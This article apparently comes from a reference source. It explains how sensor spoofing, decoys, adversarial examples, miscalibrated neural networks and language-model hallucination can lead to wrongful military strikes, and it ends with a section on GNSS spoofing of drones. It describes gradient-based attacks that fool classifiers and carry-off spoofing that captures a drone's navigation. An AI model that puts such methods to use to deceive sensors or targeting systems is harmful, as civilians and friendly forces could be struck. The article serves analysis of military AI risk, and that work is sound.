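# Sensor spoofing and confident AI errors as causes of wrongful military engagements

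## What happens between a sensor reading and a shot

Armed forces find many of their targets with sensors such as radars, cameras, infrared seekers and radio receivers. Software turns the readings into a picture of what is out there, and a person or a machine uses that picture to decide whether to fire. The picture can be false because an enemy is *spoofing* the sensor, which means sending it a false signal that it processes as real. It can also be false without any deception, because a learned model (software that engineers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand) gives a confident answer that its input does not support. Either error can lead to a *wrongful engagement*, in which a force uses a weapon against a person or object, such as a civilian, a friendly soldier or a neutral ship, that it would not have attacked had it known the facts. The term applies whether or not the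 attack was legal.

Both kinds of error must pass through the same *engagement chain* before they can hurt anyone. The chain runs from detection through tracking, identification and decision to weapon release, and it is part of a longer process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into a four-phase cycle: setting goals, drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The shot comes in the third phase, but the decision to fire may be based on a target list compiled weeks earlier.

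### One aircraft, from detection to release

Take an unknown aircraft that approaches an air-defence battery. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

**Detection.** The radar sends out pulses and measures how much energy returns from each small cell of sky. Noise alone produces some energy, so the receiver compares each cell with a threshold, reports a detection where the energy exceeds it, and discards the rest. Designers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept. If a scan covers a million cells and noise crosses the threshold in one cell in a million, the radar will report about one nonexistent object per scan. For each detection, the radar passes on a range, a bearing, a time and perhaps a closing speed. In a simple design, it doesn't pass on how far the energy exceeded the threshold, so later stages can't distinguish a return that barely exceeded it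 from one that exceeded it tenfold.

**Track.** One detection gives no course. Tracking software therefore links detections from successive scans into a *track*, its running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. A common method, the Kalman filter, stores a best estimate of position and velocity together with a matrix that describes how far off the estimate may be. At each scan the filter predicts where the object should appear and looks for a detection close to that point. If z is the new measurement, ẑ the predicted one and S the expected scatter of the difference between them, the filter accepts the measurement when

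(z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the designer chooses. The filter then moves its estimate towards the measurement and reduces its stated uncertainty. In the standard linear version the size of that reduction depends on how noisy the designer assumed the sensor to be, and the value of the measurement plays no part in it. A false signal that falls inside the limit thus makes the track look more certain by exactly as much as a true one would. The track passes on a position and a course. It usually leaves out the rival explanations, for example that two aircraft crossed and the software swapped them.

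**Identification.** Software or an operator now labels the object as, for example, hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. The evidence may include the flight path, the shape of the radar return, a camera image, or the reply from a transponder, a radio that answers a query with a code. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.55 to "military jet", 0.30 to "airliner" and 0.15 to "private plane", a display that shows only "military jet" hides the 45 per cent chance that the aircraft is something else.

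An uncertain estimate about a person can also become a fixed label, as in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case in which a military watches a town through phones, cameras and social media. An algorithm gives a man named Christo a risk score of seven out of ten. The system classes everyone who scores seven or above as a member of the opposing army, and from then on it treats a seven the same as a ten. Because the case is fictional, it can illustrate this mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

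At the **decision** step, a commander, or in some weapons the software, compares the labelled track with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. The result is an instruction to fire a particular weapon at a particular track immediately. The grounds for it may be kept in a log, but the launcher can fire without them. In the Airwars story, some of the evidence is lost earlier, when the analyst, who has three minutes to review the evidence on Christo, skips part of it and confirms the label. The unit's command then receives a finished intelligence report and signs off quickly. The items in that report are also less independent than they look, because the text message that raised the alarm and the social media posts that seemed to support it both reached the analyst through machine translation. One weakness in the translation could have corrupted both. This would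 be a *common-mode failure*, in which a single flaw or deception makes several things fail together.

At release, the weapon receives coordinates, or a description for its own seeker to match. The information behind the shot then starts to go out of date. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, for example, covers 15 kilometres in a minute. A homing missile partly makes up for this by detecting objects and choosing among them itself, but this can introduce further errors. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), crews firing missiles that lock on only after launch are to use tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on, which the seeker itself does not guarantee.

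### How false information enters

The errors can be sorted by whether an adversary induced them and by whether they arose in the sensor, the model or the database.

| Error | What happens | Adversary? | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise drowns the sensor's signal, so that it reads nothing or reads badly | Yes | Sensor |
| Spoofing | The sensor accepts a false signal as real | Yes | Sensor |
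| Decoy | A physical object or cloud of material looks to the sensor like a real target | Yes | Sensor or model |
| Adversarial example | Someone alters an input on purpose so that a learned model misreads it | Yes | Model |
| Distribution shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Usually not | Model |
| Hallucination | A model gives a confident output that its input does not support | No | Model |
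| Stale data | A record that was once true no longer is | Usually not | Database |
| Noise or fault | The sensor misreads without outside help | No | Sensor |

Some of these entries are hard to classify. A radar that detects a decoy may be working correctly, since the decoy is a real object that reflects the pulse; the error occurs when software or a person misidentifies it. Jamming by itself creates no target, but it becomes dangerous when tracking software fills in missing data by extending the last known course, because the battery is then aiming with outdated information. An enemy who breaks into a network can also plant a false record, so database errors can result from attack as well as neglect.

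Distribution shift can occur without enemy action, though an enemy can exploit it by moving into terrain missing from the model's training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a system that may do badly in the tropics because developers trained it on many kinds of terrain but checked and adjusted it only in temperate Europe. Both cases are hypothetical. Such failures are hard to notice from inside a unit, which makes monitoring after deployment important. The US Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for automatic target identification. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines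 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in the field.

Whether an adversary is involved affects what a test can prove. Noise and unfamiliar terrain produce errors at some rate, which a trial in realistic conditions can estimate. But an opponent picks the place, time and input that work best for him, so a low error rate in an ordinary trial is weak evidence that the system will withstand an attack. Where the error enters the system affects the remedy. A camera may expose a signal that fooled a radar, but it won't correct an outdated entry in the target list used with both sensors. Afterwards, the two kinds of cause can be hard to tell apart, since a spoofed track and an ordinary misreading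 may leave the same wrong label in the log.

### Two senses of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" usually refers to a language model stating something that its input does not support, such as a phrase that an intercepted message never contained or a meeting that no report mentions. The term is also used more loosely for any system that detects something that is not there. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, uses it in this looser sense, for outputs that arise when an AI system perceives "patterns or objects that are nonexistent", and warns that such outputs could lead to attacks on civilians.

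Computer vision researchers would usually call a report of a nonexistent object in an image a *false positive*. Airwars uses that term for errors by algorithms that identify combatants based on their contacts, but uses "hallucinations" for errors by language models that translate and sort social media posts. The distinction is useful because false positives are easier to measure and control. Engineers can count a detector's false positives against labelled images, and an operator can reduce them by raising the threshold, though the detector will then miss more real targets. Language models have no comparable setting for invented sentences. An invented sentence is also fluent, and a reader who doesn't know the original language has little to check it against.

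### Where a person can stop the process

An *autonomous weapon* selects and engages targets without further human action once it is activated. It need not contain AI; Blanchard and Bruun point out that some classifications include landmines. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who decide on the attack. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, and decision-support systems across several phases. They infer from this that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to lethal force, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it.

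When a person can intervene depends on the type of weapon. With a fully autonomous weapon, the last sure chance comes before activation, when a commander chooses the area, the duration and the kind of target. The Department of Defense also recognises an operator-supervised version, in which a person can watch and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its semi-autonomous category covers weapons that engage only individual targets or specific groups selected by an operator. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The machine may still detect, track, identify and prioritise potential targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore fire on a target that the machine misidentified and the operator approved.

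A supervised autonomous weapon fires unless someone objects, whereas a decision-support system's recommendation leads to a shot only if someone approves it. Haste weakens both safeguards. The weapon's supervisor may run out of time to object, and the user of a decision-support system may approve a recommendation without checking it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

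US policy also requires the weapon itself to end an engagement or ask the operator for further input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. This protects against a weapon straying only if the weapon can detect that it has strayed. If it relies on satellite navigation and the enemy is spoofing the signals, it may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is well outside.

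In practice the two categories overlap. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes depending on the mission, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. The human role may also change soon. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an unreleased April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine includes a chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision says that in current practice a human initiates the action, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the forecast came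 true, people who now have to approve a step before it happens would instead have to notice a wrong one and intervene.

### Which errors lead to a wrongful shot

A false positive is a report of a target where there is none. The rest of the chain exists to attack targets, so a shot follows unless somebody catches the error. A *false negative*, a failure to report a target that is there, normally leads to no shot. It may do the force serious harm, for example by letting an enemy tank drive on, but it is not a wrongful engagement.

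False positives can also outnumber correct alerts when real targets are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 vehicles on a road are military, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of the military ones and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It will flag 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones. About five out of six alerts will be for civilian vehicles, even though the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind.

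The exceptions are false negatives in which the software misses something that should prevent an attack. If it correctly finds a military vehicle but misses the family standing beside it, the commander approves a strike after underestimating the harm to civilians. If it misses a friendly marking, such as a recognition panel on a roof or a transponder's reply, the commander lacks the one fact that would have stopped the attack. These errors cause deaths as directly as false positives do. The danger shown by an experiment in deceiving a detector therefore depends on what was hidden. A printed pattern that hides a tank from a drone protects the tank's crew and endangers no bystander, but one that hid a red cross could lead to an attack on medics or patients.

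A missile strike on an inflatable decoy launcher counts as wrongful in the sense used here, because the force would not have attacked had it known the launcher was fake. If the decoy stood in an empty field, however, the only loss is the missile.

### The US definition of an unintended engagement

The U.S. Department of Defense uses the term *unintended engagement*, which is close to "wrongful engagement" but not identical. The department defines it as force against people or things that neither the commander nor the weapon's operator meant to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

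The department's glossary lists the causes under a separate entry for *failure*, which it defines as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. They include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. They also include hostile acts such as cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures. The list is expressly open-ended. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quoted nearly the same wording from the directive's first edition of 2012. The wording's age may explain why distribution shift and hallucination have no entry of their own and have to fit under "malfunctions" or "unanticipated situations". The 2023 text does mention adversarial attacks elsewhere, among the design duties for weapons that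 use AI. The wording may change again, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

The same entry defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department does not ask for the lowest possible risk, which it notes a weapon could reach by never engaging anything. As with the radar operator's threshold, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for a given number of hits.

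The definition also depends on intention, and a deceived commander still intends his shot. A weapon that veers off and strikes a bus has plainly carried out an unintended engagement. But if an analyst and a commander order Christo's death after studying a false report about him, they hit the man they meant to hit. Read literally, the definition may not cover that case, even though a false identification caused it and nobody would have fired had they known the facts.

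## Theory: why a model can be wrong and confident

In the air-defence example, a classifier gave "military jet" a score of 0.55, which an operator will probably read as a 55 per cent chance that the label is right. But the formula for the score includes no check against the truth. The operator's reading is safe only if someone has checked the classifier's past results and found that labels scored around 0.55 were right about 55 per cent of the time.

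### Where the confidence score comes from

Most image classifiers are neural networks. They pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic and end with one raw score for each class they learned in training. The *softmax* function converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k, and the sum is over all classes. Raw scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.7 produce the 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 of the example. If further training tripled all three scores, the ranking would stay the same but "military jet" would rise to 0.84. The reported confidence therefore depends partly on how much training has scaled up the raw scores, which may have little to do with how often the classifier is right. Softmax outputs also always sum to one across the classes the classifier has learned, so a classifier trained on three kinds of aircraft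 will divide the total among those three even when the radar has picked up a flock of geese.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the stated confidence. Of 100 identifications at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a real model falls short, they sorted its predictions into bins of similar confidence and computed the *expected calibration error*:

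ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For each bin Bₘ, acc is the share of correct predictions and conf is the average confidence. The formula weights the gap between them by the bin's share of all n predictions.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 for an older five-layer design. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest a reason, though they don't claim to have proved it. Training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability, and once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the share of new images misclassified fell from 29 to 27 per cent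 while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw scores by a single number T, which engineers fit on examples held back from training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the ranking, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network it cut the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. But the method assumes that the held-back examples resemble what the model will meet in use, and that assumption fails when a unit moves to a new theatre.

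Later researchers kept using temperature scaling but re-examined how well neural networks are calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer families of models and used temperature scaling as a baseline, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends between models. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still used temperature scaling as its main benchmark. The 2017 figures are best read as measurements of the networks of that time.

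Even a well-calibrated model may be little use. If one vehicle in 100 is a missile launcher, software that gives every vehicle a 1 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose a target. A low average error can also hide a large error among the few high-confidence predictions that lead to a shot. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore describe a second measure, which reports only the error in the worst bin.

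### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of networks becomes more confident when an input resembles nothing in its training, whereas a cautious classifier would become less confident. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

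The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by an ever larger number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the raw score of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ holds the region's weights for that class, ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the sum of the input values multiplied by those weights, and aₖ is a constant. One class has the steepest slope, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a confidence that approaches 100 per cent. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and regions in which two classes have identical weights, which hardly ever occur in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling can't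 prevent the result, because a growing lead divided by a fixed T still grows.

The theorem's relevance to targeting is limited because it needs inputs that can grow forever, whereas a pixel can't be brighter than white and a real sensor saturates. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea on images by scaling up random noise until ordinary networks' confidence reached 99.9 per cent. This took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range of pixel values, and the networks' confidence still exceeded 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the images. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites an earlier experiment in which networks identified what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with over 99.6 per cent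 confidence.

A different architecture can avoid the problem. A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance from stored examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that its confidence spreads almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from all of them. They also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence to noise and to the most misleading variations of it. For a network trained on ten categories of photographs, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.76 on photographs from a similar collection with other categories. A farm lorry that looks somewhat like a launcher resembles those photographs more than it resembles noise, so the training may be least effective on such lookalikes, which are the cases where a targeting system most needs it.

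### Many small changes that add up

A very small alteration to an input can be enough to make an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how this is possible with a model that only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the input and η the attacker's change, the score becomes

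w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

An attacker who can change each input value by at most ε can raise the score most by increasing every value with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every value with a negative weight by ε. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of input values, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

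In an invented example, an image has 10,000 pixels, the average weight is 0.05, and the attacker changes each pixel by 1 per cent of its range, in whichever direction raises the score of one class. That score rises by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5, which in softmax multiplies the odds of that class by about 148. Random noise of the same size would move the score by only about 0.05, because most of the increases and decreases cancel. This difference explains why a classifier can work well in rain and haze and still fail against an opponent who chooses the direction of every change.

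For a deep network, the attacker uses the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the network's error, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits. Changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range left the digits legible to people, but the network misread 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On photographs, they changed another network's answer by shifting pixels by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

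Training the network on digits altered to cause errors cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing, leaving error rates between 86 and 90 per cent. Examples built against the original network also caused errors in the retrained one 19.6 per cent of the time, and examples built against the retrained network caused errors in the original 40.9 per cent of the time. An enemy may therefore not need a copy of the exact model he wants to deceive, and two different models that agree on an image may both be wrong for the same reason.

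Later work disputed the linear explanation more than the phenomenon itself. If networks behaved like simple sums around each input, an image and its altered version would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false, but acknowledges that attacks based on the explanation work. The sum above is exact for a linear model but only a rough guide to a deep one. It also does not show whether a pattern painted on a vehicle would still fool a model when distance, angle and light change, which physical experiments would have to test.

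### Why language models invent

A language model begins as a *base model*, which learns from a large body of text how probable each string of words is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask how often a base model would produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true. They answer by comparing writing a statement with judging whether one is true.

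Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any base model can take it: an item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of items that the model misjudges in this way, and err the probability that it writes an error itself. Then

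err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures the model's miscalibration at that one threshold. If there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small. The model will then write errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges them.

The factor of two comes from adding the error rates on the two halves of the test. If the model accepts a share q of the plausible errors as valid, each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share q of its output. If it rejects true statements that make up a share r of real text, calibration implies that about r of its own output also falls below the threshold. True statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be errors. Each half of the test contributes half its error rate to err_iiv, so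 q + r is twice err_iiv.

The bound is most informative about facts that follow no pattern. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model find the right one. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. Their result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which argued that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Facts such as which family lives in a building or who uses a phone number also follow no pattern, and the relevant records may mention each only once.

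The bound covers less than the paper's title suggests. The birthday result concerns facts that a model has to retain from training, while an analyst may use a model to translate or summarise a message it is given. The share of facts seen once in training can't be used to estimate how often the model would add a phrase to that message. The general bound is uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because each has one right answer and one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| equals 1. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. With two options, the model's error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same design could achieve, which could be close to zero for an easy question.

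Kalai and colleagues also explain why models still invent answers after the later training that turns a base model into a product. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who trains a model for high scores also trains it to guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

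Guessing certainly maximises the score when answers are marked only right or wrong. It is less clear how much of the fabrication in deployed models results from such scoring, because a survey of scoring rules can't measure how much would disappear under different rules. Developers can also train models to be cautious without waiting for the benchmarks to change, and later training has already reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions.

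Several writers have claimed that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for calibrated base models, since a program that used a database and a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never invent anything. But such a program would also answer very little. Other theoretical work they cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An armed force that buys a translation tool would have to choose how often the tool may leave a passage blank.

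### When a second sensor adds nothing

A natural safeguard against a confident error is to check with a second sensor. Whether that helps depends on how rare the targets are and whether the sensors err independently. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and a classifier detects 90 per cent of launchers but also flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It will flag 9 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so only 31 per cent of the vehicles it flags are launchers.

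Bayes' rule gives the same result and shows what a second sensor would add. Before any alarm, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 10 to 990. An alarm is 45 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (0.90 / 0.02), so it multiplies the odds by 45, which gives a probability of 31 per cent. If a second sensor with the same rates also raises an alarm, *sensor fusion* software, which combines readings into one estimate, will multiply the odds by 45 again. The resulting probability of 95 per cent is correct if the sensors err independently.

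Now suppose the same deception misleads both sensors, so that the second raises an alarm whenever the first does. The second alarm contains no new information, but the software still multiplies by 45.

| Vehicles with an alarm from every sensor in use | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers | Share the software reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9 | 19.8 | 31% | 31% |
| Two independent sensors | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% | 95% |
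| Two sensors deceived alike | 9 | 19.8 | 31% | 95% |

If the rules required at least 90 per cent confidence before an attack, a single sensor would never reach that level. The two deceived sensors would clear about 29 vehicles for attack, about 20 of which would not be launchers. In this case the extra sensor makes a wrongful engagement more likely.

If even one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, and the sensors are otherwise independent, the share of double alarms that are correct drops from 95 to about 78 per cent. Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes a shared cause less likely, because a decoy must then have, for example, both the right shape and the right heat. Running two learned models on the same camera image offers weaker protection, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others.

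Because launchers are rare, a test that includes many of them can also make the classifier's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. In a trial with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the same classifier would raise 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be right. Engineers could calibrate its confidence perfectly on that trial, but on the road with 10 launchers in 1,000 vehicles, only 31 per cent of its alarms would be right.

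### From one error to a hundred

Weapons can also share errors. Compare two forces of 100 weapons each. In one, every weapon has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. In the other, all the weapons carry the same flaw, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the day's conditions trigger it. Both forces average one failure per day. With independent faults, the chance that ten or more weapons fail on the same day is less than one in ten million, and the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. With the shared flaw, all 100 fail on one day in 100.

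Testing is also less likely to expose a shared fault. A one-day trial of all 100 weapons would show at least one failure 63 per cent of the time if the faults were independent, but only 1 per cent of the time if they were shared. The 1 per cent figure would no longer apply once an enemy discovered what triggers the fault and could cause it deliberately.

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bases his case against autonomous weapons on the difference between how machines and people fail. Identical weapons carry identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. People vary, and he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way. He argues that even if an autonomous weapon fails less often than a person, a fleet of them could do far more damage at once.

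He measures the danger by *damage potential*, the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. This harm depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the area the weapon can reach and the time until someone intervenes. He compares two weapons that home in on radar transmitters. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both misidentified civilian radars as hostile in the same way, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

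Scharre adds the theory of *normal accidents*, from Charles Perrow's book of that name. Perrow studied systems that are complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, so that a failure spreads before anyone can respond. He argued that serious accidents in such systems may be rare but will happen eventually.

His main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal entered an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open while its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve. An engagement chain can be as tightly coupled if a false track is labeled hostile and leads to a launch order within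 seconds.

Perrow's accidents grow out of several small, different faults, whereas a common-mode failure has a single cause. Scharre's example of a common-mode failure is the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused rose over the flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Having many generators didn't help because one wave could reach nearly all of them, just as having two sensors doesn't help against a deception that works on both.

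### Objections and the missing rate

The study of *high-reliability organisations* offers a rival to normal accident theory, attributing safety to habits such as deferring to expertise and learning from failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carrier and submarine communities have excellent safety records with complex technology, and that scholars have proposed such organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons. It criticises the scope of both theories when applied to software-heavy military systems, and looks for causes of accidents in how forces buy and develop the software. Carrier crews also gain most of their experience in peacetime, when no opponent is inventing new inputs to confuse them.

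Scharre's preferred safeguard is a person who must approve each engagement and can stop after the first mistake. But *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2016, suggests that teams of people and machines would not, on their own, ensure that unintended harm is prevented. A person who sees only the fusion software's 95 per cent confidence has no reason to object.

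Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that human forces share errors too. Soldiers who learned to recognise vehicles from the same pictures and heard the same false warning may all fire on the same kind of lorry. Comparing soldiers to 100 independent weapons therefore understates how likely they are to make the same mistake. The reply weakens Scharre's contrast but doesn't remove it, since soldiers who share a briefing still differ in position, eyesight and willingness to wait, whereas copies of a program give the same output for the same input.

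The defenders can also point out that software is easier to correct than soldiers. Retraining an army takes months, while one update could remove a flaw from every weapon that receives it. Scharre accepts that even a fully autonomous weapon can be corrected before its next mission. Updates help most with flaws that recur over a long campaign, and least when an enemy exploits a flaw once, on a large scale, before anyone has diagnosed it. An update may not reach weapons already in the air, and it can introduce a new flaw into every weapon that receives it.

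Theory can't establish how often these conditions arise in combat. The 1 per cent failure rate and the two sensors' error rates are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. Realistic values would require data on how often an enemy's deception reaches several sensors at once and how far the battlefield differs from the training data. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable doesn't supply a rate either, since almost anything with a fixed chance of happening will happen given enough time. Scharre warns that designers often can't predict the accident rate of a complex system accurately.

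## Experiments that deceive navigation, lidar and radar

Satellite navigation receivers, lidars and radars all measure distance by timing a signal. An attacker can change the measured distance by sending a false signal at the right moment. The rest of the engagement chain can then produce a false result even if it works as designed. Researchers have measured how well such attacks work, mostly on civilian drones and self-driving cars.

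### Taking over a satellite navigation receiver

Each satellite in a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Europe's Galileo, broadcasts its position and the time of sending. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is inexact, so it has four unknowns (three coordinates and a clock error) and needs at least four satellites to solve

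ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres. If an attacker delays all the signals equally, the equations still give the right position and only the clock is wrong. To shift the position, he must give each signal a different delay, calculated for the false location he has chosen.

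The attacker must also get the receiver to follow his signals. A receiver finds a satellite by sliding an internal copy of the satellite's code along the incoming signal until the two match, and then follows the match as the satellite moves. Civilian codes are public, so anyone can generate them. In a *carry-off* attack, the counterfeit starts out aligned with the genuine signal, gradually overpowers it and then drifts away with the receiver still following it. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that the counterfeit succeeds only if it matches the genuine signal in frequency, phase and timing.

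In the best-known demonstration, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS receiver of a small helicopter drone in flight in 2012. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues described the test in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They counted a drone as captured when the attacker gained the ability to eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity. The field test achieved capture and rudimentary control, and the drone could not recover from the resulting navigation errors. Even a working autopilot will make a captured drone descend if the receiver falsely indicates that the drone is climbing.

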